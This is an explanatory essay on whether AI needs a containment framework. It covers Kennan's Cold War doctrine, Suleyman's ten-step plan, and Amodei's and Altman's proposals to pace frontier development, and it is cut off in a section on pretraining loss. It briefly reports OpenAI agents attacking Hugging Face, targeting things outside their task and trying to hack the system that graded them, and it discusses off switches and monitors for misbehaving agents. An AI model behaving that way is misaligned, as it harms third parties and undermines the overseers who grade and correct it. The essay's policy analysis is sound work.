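# Does AI need a strategic containment framework, and what would it involve?

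## What it means to contain a technology

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), containment means keeping a powerful technology under society's control by limiting how fast it advances, how far it spreads or what people may do with it. A containment framework combines technical, legal, commercial and international measures for this purpose. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models yet built, and the superintelligence that may follow them, which would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work.

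In September 2026, several of the people who build frontier models supported part of the idea. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) in The New York Times. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should be slower. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that the companies were free to slow down and should stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute is partly about whether to slow down and partly about whether ordinary law and voluntary restraint are enough or AI needs controls designed for it.

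### From Kennan to Suleyman

The term "containment" comes from the Cold War. In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, cabled a long analysis of Soviet conduct to Washington, and the next year he reworked it as a magazine article signed "X". There Kennan (1947) called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He meant that the United States should calmly meet Soviet pressure with counter-pressure wherever it appeared, for as long as necessary. He thought the Soviet leaders were in no hurry and would back away from firm resistance. If they were held in check for ten or fifteen years, their system might change from within, and he expected the policy to end in "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". The Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* places the doctrine between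 appeasing the Soviet Union and rolling it back, and traces its influence on American policy over four decades. The Atlantic Council lists the Marshall Plan of economic aid to Europe in 1948 and the NATO alliance in 1949 among the instruments of containment. Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan* explains that Kennan mainly had in mind economic and political pressure, applied selectively, and he disliked the military form the policy took.

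Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, applied the word "containment" to technology in his book *The Coming Wave*. An extract, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023), defines containment as the power to control a technology, limit it and, where necessary, shut it down, whether it is still in the laboratory or already in use. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), published a few months later, adapts Kennan's idea. Suleyman kept the breadth of the effort, which would run from engineering and company culture to laws, treaties and public pressure, and the expectation that it would last a generation. He dropped the idea of an enemy and wants a balance between people and their tools, so that the technology stays safe and controlled while people go on using it. He also rejected the idea of sealing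 AI in a box, except for a few things such as rogue AI malware.

Mustafa Suleyman's favourite example of successful containment is civil aviation. In an Axios interview, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he credited "an extremely strict licensing regime" for the safety of modern aircraft. On this understanding, a technology can be contained even if millions of people use it every day.

The analogy with Kennan is weaker in one respect, because his policy put pressure on a government that could decide to yield, which is something a technology cannot do. Any AI framework instead puts pressure on companies, states and users. Many of them are also the people the framework is supposed to protect, and it depends on their consent.

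### Four uses of the word

People now use "containment" for at least four different things. Some still use it as Kennan did, for holding back a rival state. Responsible Statecraft (2023), for instance, applied his objections to militarised containment to American policy toward China. Computer scientists use it for running a program in a sealed environment, often called a sandbox, with no route to the internet or other machines, so that testers can see what the program does without risk to anyone outside. Sandboxing is a laboratory precaution and does not restrict who may build the next model, or when.

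Suleyman's own use of "contain" has moved some way toward the sandbox sense. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He defines "contain" as "secure and control" and pairs it with "align", which he explains as making the system care enough about humans not to harm them. In 2023 he wanted to contain a technology spreading through society, whereas here he means a particular machine. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company could fully contain its own machine without doing anything to contain the technology in society.

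The argument over a containment framework is about two other things: how far AI spreads, and how fast or how far its capability grows.

Policy aimed at spread, often called nonproliferation, tries to keep a dangerous capability from reaching more actors. A capability can spread through theft and copying, or because rivals reproduce it independently and more cheaply. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a batch of Chinese models that came within a few percent of the leading American ones of the time, at about a tenth of the price. It also describes small models from the Chinese Qwen family that run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the leading models of a year earlier. If that pattern holds, limits on spread will seldom do much more than delay it, though the delay may be worthwhile.

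Controls on pace and capability govern which AIs get built at all. The most exact definition of pacing available comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, wrote in response to an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. It defines "pacing the frontier" as regulating when developers in one country, or across the world, build AIs that exceed a set level of capability. A capability limit is similar, but it bars developers from passing a set level until some condition holds, however long that takes.

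A policy can restrict a technology's spread without limiting how fast the leading developers advance it, but those developers can then go on as fast as they like, with fewer competitors. A policy that slows only the leaders lets everyone else catch up. US controls on the sale of advanced chips to China are hard to classify because they both slow the spread of a technology and hold back a rival state.

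### Market-led development

The usual alternative to a framework is market-led development, in which firms decide what to build and when, under general law. The main checks on them are customers, investors, rivals and courts. General law includes contract, fraud, consumer protection, competition and criminal law. The most important part for this debate is product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product hurts someone. A firm that releases a dangerous model can lose customers and then be held liable in court.

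Sacks holds a clear version of this view. He does not object to companies choosing to slow down. Constantin reports that he opposes waiving antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to agree to hold back, and opposes replacing product liability with an approval process. He sees the request for a waiver as a request to "form a cartel". He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

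Liability can be stricter than the phrase "market-led" suggests. From 9 December 2026, the European Union applies strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Liability differs from a containment framework mainly in timing. It lets a firm act and makes it pay for harm afterwards, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the firm careful, whereas a framework sets conditions the firm must meet before it acts.

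Few people hold either extreme position. Voluntary restraint by companies is close to Sacks's position. Suleyman has said that Microsoft will stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. Anthropic has asked for binding audits of frontier models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* recounts. Audits alone would let companies choose what they build but would open their work to inspection. Amodei has more recently gone further, proposing a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds successively better AI with little human involvement. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman want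 AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Government licensing modeled on aviation would be stricter still, and outright prohibition is the strictest option.

One person can hold several of these positions, depending on the use. Suleyman told Axios that he would license the most powerful systems and ban AI from election campaigns, and he leads a team whose stated purpose is to build a form of superintelligence. Another school of thought falls outside this range, because its advocates accept that the technology will advance and spread and would focus on stronger defences against misuse.

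### How a frontier model is made and released

Whether any of these limits could work depends on where in the making of a model it would apply.

To build AI, developers first need specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Few companies can design the best of these chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so a government can most easily see who is buying what at this stage. It could restrict sales or require owners to register large data centres.

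The developer then trains the model, starting with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are close to random. Software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict what follows, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model predicts text well and has picked up a good deal of factual knowledge and reasoning ability. Later rounds of training reward it for solving problems, following instructions and refusing certain requests. The scale of training is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. According to Suleyman, training compute for large models grew a billionfold in about a decade. A regulator could cap training compute, require notice before a large training run, or require tests at set points during training.

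A developer's staff can use a new model before its public release, including to design its successor. Recursive self-improvement would take place at this stage, inside the company. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not cover it, which is one reason recent proposals address development as well as release.

Training produces a file containing the finished weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and making another copy costs almost nothing. Limits at this stage consist of security against theft and rules about publication. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall these open-weight models. Users can also retrain the models to stop them from refusing requests.

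Developers that keep their weights private run the model on their own machines and sell access through an app or a programming interface. They can refuse some requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, or offer their strongest model only to selected customers. These limits are the easiest of all to adjust and reverse, but they last only as long as no one else has the weights.

Suleyman is confident that people can stay in control of AI partly because it depends on physical infrastructure. He told Axios that AI needs chips and fibre-optic cables, and that the internet is fairly well policed even where a model is open. His argument seems right for building frontier models, but it is less convincing for older capabilities, because a model that runs on a phone doesn't need a data centre or a connection that anyone could police.

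### Five questions for any framework

A proposal to contain AI is hard to judge until its authors have answered the following.

1. What does it limit? The candidates include chips, training compute, measured ability, the rate of improvement, the publication of weights and particular uses. There is a trade-off among them. Compute is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do, while ability is the thing people care about and is much harder to measure.

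2. What triggers the limit? Many proposals rely on a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which set safeguards become compulsory. The wording matters a great deal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating in its own safety rules, in one of its models, as Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relates for the campaign group ControlAI. Failing to rule out an ability is different from demonstrating it, and a threshold has to specify which of the two counts.

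3. Who decides? It could be the developer, an outside evaluator, a regulator, a court or an international body. Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold. A company that writes its own rules can also reorganise the people who apply them. Moving the decision outside does not settle the matter, though: Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

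4. How does anyone check compliance? Verification is the means by which one party confirms that another is keeping to a limit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence-policy institute, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The objection is a strong one against any treaty that tried to count "AIs". It has less force against limits on chips and chip factories, which are physical objects and which the institute itself names among the inputs that countries are competing over.

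5. What lifts the limit? Kennan had an answer for his own policy, which was to last until Soviet power broke up or mellowed. Altman and Brockman have the beginnings of one, since they would require safeguards before each step up in capability, and Amodei wants to slow down so that work on preventing harm can catch up. Neither formula is complete until someone says how good the safeguards must be, and who will confirm it. Suleyman offers no end point for superintelligence, which he thinks people would have to contain and align "constantly, in perpetuity". Without a condition for lifting it, a temporary limit can harden into a permanent ban that nobody openly chose, or lapse on a fixed date whether or not the danger has passed.

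## The case for containing AI as a whole

Suleyman has made the broadest case for containment. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Bhaskar treat AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, as a single wave of technology that will reach almost everyone. He made much the same argument about AI alone in *Containment for AI* in January 2024. His worry begins well before superintelligence, with what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", the point at which AI can pursue complicated goals with little oversight, and it grows as more people get hold of such systems.

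### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Foundational technologies spread and become cheaper. In the 1440s Europe had a single printing press of Gutenberg's kind, and fifty years later it had about a thousand. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars by 1893, whereas the world now has around two billion combustion engines. Demand pushes costs down, and lower costs create more demand. As a technology spreads, its makers also lose control of what people do with it. Suleyman (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, an extract from the book, recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified when most of them wanted music. In the 2024 essay Suleyman calls the pattern of spread a "seemingly immutable law", to which nuclear weapons are at best "a very partial and uneasy exception".

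2. Four features of AI make its spread unusually dangerous. Asymmetry means that a few people can do enormous harm. Suleyman remembers a seminar speaker who showed how cheap benchtop DNA synthesisers had become and warned that one person could probably kill a billion people. Hyper-evolution is the speed of improvement: the technology changes week by week, while legislation takes years. AI is also "omni-use", so the same system might help a chemist find an antibiotic or a poison, and a regulator can hardly ban one use without affecting the other. Finally, autonomy means that AI systems act without constant supervision, in ways their makers cannot always predict.

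3. People have very strong incentives to build it. Governments fear falling behind their rivals. Researchers want to publish, and DeepMind learned early on that this mattered to leading scientists when they chose an employer. Companies want the profits, the world needs better sources of food and energy, and plenty of scientists simply want to make history. A government might restrain its own companies and laboratories, but it cannot remove foreign competition.

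4. Unchecked spread and a crude clampdown would both end badly. If everyone has access, somebody may eventually cause a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. A frightened government might then impose almost any degree of surveillance to prevent the next one. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not think that giving up new technology offers an escape, because ageing populations and scarce resources would then bring decline.

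5. Society therefore needs many controls that reinforce one another, to keep it on what Suleyman and Bhaskar call the "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia. Regulation is too slow to do this alone.

The law of spread is weaker than it looks. People call a technology foundational because it spread, so any list of foundational technologies will seem to confirm the law, and governments have had more success restricting some other technologies. But the argument for containment depends only on the claim that AI will spread unless somebody stops it, and the falling cost of AI makes that hard to doubt. Suleyman saw evidence of this first-hand at Inflection AI, which he co-founded, when his team matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a model one twenty-fifth the size.

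Asymmetry is more open to dispute, because defenders can use the same tools as attackers. The prediction about autonomy has held up well. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) mentions a recent attack by OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike the other features, autonomy doesn't depend on spread, because a system that acts unpredictably is dangerous even if only one company has it.

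### The ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar picture their plan as concentric circles. The innermost steps concern code and laboratories, and the outermost involve the whole public. They think no step would be enough by itself.

1. Technical safety. Governments and companies pay for an "Apollo program" in AI safety and biosafety, and researchers carry it out. Their hardest task is a reliable off switch, which may have to work on systems that exist in many copies or that resist it. Gervet, in notes on the book, gives a suggested figure: leading organisations would have to spend about 20% of their research effort on safety and share what they find.

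2. Audits. Outside auditors check that safety measures work. AI companies check who their customers are, as banks do, and makers of synthetic DNA screen every order.

3. Choke points. Governments slow development at the places where a few firms control supply. Suleyman and Bhaskar's main example is the export controls on advanced chips that the United States imposed on China in October 2022. They also point to cloud computing, where six companies dominate.

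4. Makers. Critics of AI go to work on it and build in controls from the start, because "credible critics must be practitioners".

5. Businesses. Founders and investors set up companies whose structure commits them to a social purpose as well as profit. Suleyman and Bhaskar admit that making this work is "incredibly hard".

6. Governments. States build technology themselves, hire people who understand it, and license the developers of the most sophisticated systems. They also move taxes from labour toward capital. The book gives average American rates of 25% on labour and 5% on equipment and software.

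7. Alliances. Rival states negotiate treaties and create an AI Audit Authority, an international body that would monitor the technology without directly building or regulating it.

8. Culture. Engineers and scientists report their failures promptly, and stop to think about consequences before they build or publish. Suleyman and Bhaskar want an equivalent of the doctor's Hippocratic oath.

9. Movements. Citizens demand all this, through campaigns and through citizens' assemblies.

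10. Coherence. Everyone involved makes the other nine steps fit together. This is the only step without an obvious person or body to carry it out.

The list of things to limit is almost too long, covering chips, access to models, the right to build them and the publication of research. Suleyman and Bhaskar accept that stopping dangerous technology from spreading "means real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* reproduces. None of the steps, however, limits how capable AI may become.

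The trigger is vague too. "The most sophisticated AI systems" is a reasonable description of what to license, but an inspector could not apply it without a measured threshold. Most of the other steps would operate all the time, with no trigger. Decisions would be split among several bodies. Governments would issue licences, companies would design their own structures, and the Audit Authority would monitor. The Authority would have no power to intervene if it found a dangerous system that the country's government had licensed.

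Verification is the best-developed part of the plan, since banks already check their customers and auditors already inspect companies. The difficulty is giving outside assessors enough access to AI companies. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with access like an employee's, but according to Herrera, Suleyman said in September 2026 that the industry still had to find a neutral third party, define what the evaluators would do and set a starting date.

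Suleyman and Bhaskar write that people must walk the narrow path "forever from here on out", which suggests that the controls as a whole would be permanent. A government could still end a particular measure, such as an export control, once it had achieved its purpose.

### Whether containment is possible

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and the second-to-last is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book supports the first title. AI is hard to contain for largely the same reasons that it needs containing. It improves weekly and has uses everywhere, which makes it dangerous to leave alone and very difficult to regulate.

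Suleyman and Bhaskar soften the contradiction when they write that containment is "not possible in our current world". On this reading, present institutions and incentives rule it out, and the ten steps are meant to change them. "Must" then means that containment is needed. That need is no reason to expect success, but it can be a reason to try if containment has some chance of working and the effort would not do more good elsewhere.

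How strong this reason is depends on the odds of both success and catastrophe. When Fortune asked Suleyman about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity, he called it "not really a helpful frame". He may be right about public debate, but anyone deciding how much censorship or delay to accept needs at least a rough idea of the danger.

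The book is discouraging about the odds of success. Suleyman and Bhaskar think that only the system of nation-states, which they describe as "currently falling apart", could in principle manage the problem. In *The Coming Wave*, a review for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) accept their account of the problem but find the reliance on nation-states inconsistent, because competition between states helps drive the wave. They conclude that containment must be international and that states would have to give up some of their power. The seventh step of the plan already points in that direction. Going as far as Khooshabeh and Underwood propose makes the plan more coherent but probably less likely to succeed, since governments would have to give up power in the field where they most fear falling behind.

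Delay is a weaker goal, and these doubts count less against it. Suleyman and Bhaskar claim that governments can slow the wave in some areas, if only for a while. This is compatible with their law of spread, because a technology that nobody can block indefinitely may still be delayed. Delay also doesn't require a global movement, since a single government began the chip controls.

The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Suleyman and Bhaskar would use it to test the off switch, improve defences, pass laws and form alliances. If nobody did these things, the same dangers would arrive a few years later. A temporary delay is also hard to reconcile with the idea that containment must continue forever. It makes most sense as time to build something lasting, such as defences that work or an international body with real authority. Suleyman seems close to this view in *Containment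 for AI*, where he describes containment as "the first critical step" and not the final answer. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed Suleyman and Bhaskar's book for Diplomatic Courier in 2023, was less hopeful. He thought politics and rivalry between states might leave society able to contain only the damage from AI.

### The missing "we"

Mitcham and Fuchs also ask who would carry out the plan. They see "something deeply naive and unrealistic" in many of the proposals, and their main example is the Apollo programme for safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the Moon and raising people out of poverty. The Moon landing was extremely hard, but everyone could agree on what counted as success. Mitcham and Fuchs regard an international AI safety programme as a "wicked problem", which usually means one where people disagree about the goal and each attempt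 at a solution changes the problem.

Mitcham and Fuchs also notice how often Suleyman writes about what "we" must do, where "we" can mean him and Bhaskar, AI researchers, the West, or all of humanity. They doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. They wonder whether Suleyman suffers from what he calls "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from frightening conclusions.

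Suleyman concedes much of this criticism. He writes that "there is no functional 'we'", and his ninth step is meant to build one. In an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, he cited climate change as the precedent, saying that companies and governments responded properly only once ordinary people had made it a priority. The Apollo comparison is also fairer than the reviewers allow, because it applies only to technical research. Engineers could recognise a working off switch if they built one, although persuading every country to install it is a different kind of problem. Mitcham and Fuchs grant that European and American legislators had started on the sixth and seventh steps.

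This defence works for some of the steps, but it doesn't show that anyone could bring all ten together. Climate policy is not an encouraging precedent. Suleyman and Bhaskar include the Paris Agreement among the efforts at containment that have "only a shaky purchase". The public movement behind the agreement also took decades to grow, whereas Suleyman expects AI to change the world in years or even months.

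### Suleyman's later view

In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which he describes as extremely capable AI that serves people, works mainly in specific fields and has limited autonomy. His leading example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of the case challenges in the New England Journal of Medicine, while he says human doctors solve about 20% at most. He expects such specialised systems to be easier to contain than one that can beat people at everything.

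That is plausible for a diagnostic tool, but less so for the programme as a whole. Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion, which would have to help with almost anything, and he and Bhaskar had observed in the book that technology tends to become more general over time. On Microsoft AI's website, Suleyman says the team's mission is to build the "safest, most capable systems" that keep humans in control, but safety and capability can conflict. He said in Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", and he acknowledged in his announcement that developers of less safe superintelligence might move faster. If only one company accepted limits, it could fall behind, which is why he called for companies and governments to coordinate.

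In January 2026 Suleyman put containment ahead of alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote in a post on X, covered by LatestLY and another news report, *Microsoft AI CEO*. Containment here means limits on the AI system itself. This order makes sense because developers may get alignment wrong without noticing, and limits give them a chance to find and correct the mistake. But the limits would have to hold against a system far more intelligent than the people who set them, and in 2023 Suleyman and Bhaskar had called the off switch "an open question".

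Suleyman applied the same concern to how rivals train their models. Yildirim (2026), in *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society*, reports a September essay in which he accused Anthropic of teaching its model Claude to believe that it is conscious and entitled to rights, which he thought could make AI impossible to control. Anthropic leaves open whether its models could be conscious. That month, Microsoft published a code of conduct for its own models, with a clear chain of command, and Suleyman called on the leading companies to disclose their models' abilities to "responsible third parties".

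In November 2026 he and the historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Their discussion, *On the Eve of Abundance*, appeared in The Humanist Review, a magazine that Microsoft runs. Containment in the broad sense relies on auditors, legislators and voters who can follow what is happening, so it will suffer if the world becomes harder to comprehend.

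At the end of the month he told Axios, "If we can't align it we should not build it," and said developers should "stop entirely" in that case, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line on how much control AI should* (2026). A year earlier he had described containment and alignment as red lines for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A rule about building is stricter than one about release, but harder to apply. Developers find out whether their alignment methods work partly by training a model and testing it, so someone has to decide when the evidence is bad enough to stop.

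### The contained and the container

Suleyman now leads one of the developers he wants society to contain. Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing human-level general AI independently, and the new agreement lets it develop superintelligence alone or with other partners. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in an "expensive and crowded race". Suleyman says he rejects the idea of a race, and Fortune (2025) described the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. He has also estimated that competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience*.

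His job does not refute his argument, because the evidence that AI spreads quickly or can act unpredictably is the same whoever presents it. But his job is a reason to look closely at the details, since a licensing system could protect established companies from new competitors.

His third premise is more awkward for him, because if rivalry, profit and ambition are as strong as he and Bhaskar claim, they should influence Microsoft too. Open Magazine reports that sceptics have asked how his safety pledges would survive pressure from competitors and from shareholders who expect a return on enormous investments. Suleyman replies that Microsoft has a reputation for being careful. Another answer is the fourth of his ten steps, which is for people who worry about AI to help build it. Doing so gives him influence over one company's models, but it also adds a well-funded competitor to the race.

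So far the public has little evidence beyond Suleyman's word. Microsoft would provide much stronger evidence if it abandoned a valuable system on safety grounds or let outsiders order it to stop. In September he declined to say whether the company would join a safety pact that other leading developers were discussing. His conflict of interest is a good reason to doubt the voluntary parts of his plan, but it strengthens the case for the licences and audits, which would apply to Microsoft whatever its executives wanted.

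## The case for shared limits on capability and pace

Suleyman's plan places controls on AI but doesn't limit how capable it may become. Others in the industry want to limit its capability, or at least how fast it advances. They think development should continue, but that each large step in capability should wait until the safeguards for it are ready, and that the same rule should apply to all the leading companies. Employees were among the first to ask for this. According to Constantin, 1,134 of them backed the open letter of July 2026, which prompted the AI Futures Project to define pacing. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both published proposals.

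### Why slow down now

Amodei now favours slowing down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he writes that a pause would have made little sense when people first suggested one in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, however, go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent the time on alignment.

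Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

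Companies have published some evidence of this speed-up. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and AI agents had taken over much of their technical troubleshooting. OpenAI said people still set the research priorities. These are the company's own figures, however, and more experiments do not necessarily mean faster progress.

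METR estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Over eleven weeks from August to October, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relied mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure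 were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of scores, mostly from tasks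 with clear answers, is weak evidence for that forecast. Research also involves choosing which problems to work on, which such tests barely measure.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Its staff also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. A doubling is the best estimate available, but readers have to take part of it on trust. Amodei's argument would still hold if the true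 factor were 1.4, since that would leave noticeably less time to prepare, but at 1.1 it would depend mainly on Hugging Face.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company takes in a team of them on a continuing basis. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

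2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.

3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls on China in the meantime.

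Anthropic has committed to the first step unilaterally. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have. They would track, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, recommends similar steps for the whole industry. A notice on the website hosting Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI.

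On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Parekh summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Risk assessments. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.

2. Testing and auditing. The government or licensed outside testers examine the models and can block both releases and internal training.

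3. Embedded evaluators. Access for outsiders becomes a legal duty.

4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company waits for a set period before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

5. Pacing the frontier. Capability thresholds stop a company from training or deploying a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei still opposes a halt because he thinks it is infeasible, would deprive the world of great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His principles also need a legislature willing to adopt them. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, American AI legislation has largely stalled, though the Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, are more interested in it than the White House is.

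### Altman and Brockman's proposals

Altman and Brockman published their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They argue that competition brings progress and choice, and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. Both are reasons to keep building. They support limits because they think people should keep control over their own future, which might become impossible if AI were far enough ahead.

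Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes two principles. The first sets "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second requires proof of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

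Amodei mainly wants to limit the pace of AI development, while Altman and Brockman mainly want to limit how capable AI systems become. In practice the two limits may have much the same effect, since a capability cap that rises gradually also limits pace. They would differ most if safety research stalled, because a fixed waiting period would still expire while the cap would stay at the same level.

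### One cycle of a paced regime

A regime that combined these proposals would take every new generation of models through the same stages.

1. Measure. The company and its embedded evaluators measure the model's abilities, during training as well as at the end. They need to do this before staff put the model to work on its successor.

2. Compare. They check the results against a threshold. This can be harder than it sounds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. If crossing a threshold creates a legal duty, somebody has to settle such disagreements.

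3. Show the safeguards. The company presents evidence that its protections suit the model's level of ability. It might show, for example, that its monitors catch agents that misbehave and that thieves could not easily steal the weights. If the evidence is too weak, the company restricts the model and tries again.

4. Wait. For a set period, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not to build a more capable one.

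5. Proceed. Once the period is over and the evaluators are satisfied, the company may use the model in research and train the next generation, up to the next threshold.

Everything after the first stage depends on having something to measure. OpenAI's candidate is a number that developers already compute for every model.

### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the text-prediction stage of training. The model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts:

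L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, given the tokens before it. The loss L is the average of −ln p over the text. Perplexity is exp(L), the same measure on another scale, and lower is better for both.

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, L, is 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39) ≈ 4. This is the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

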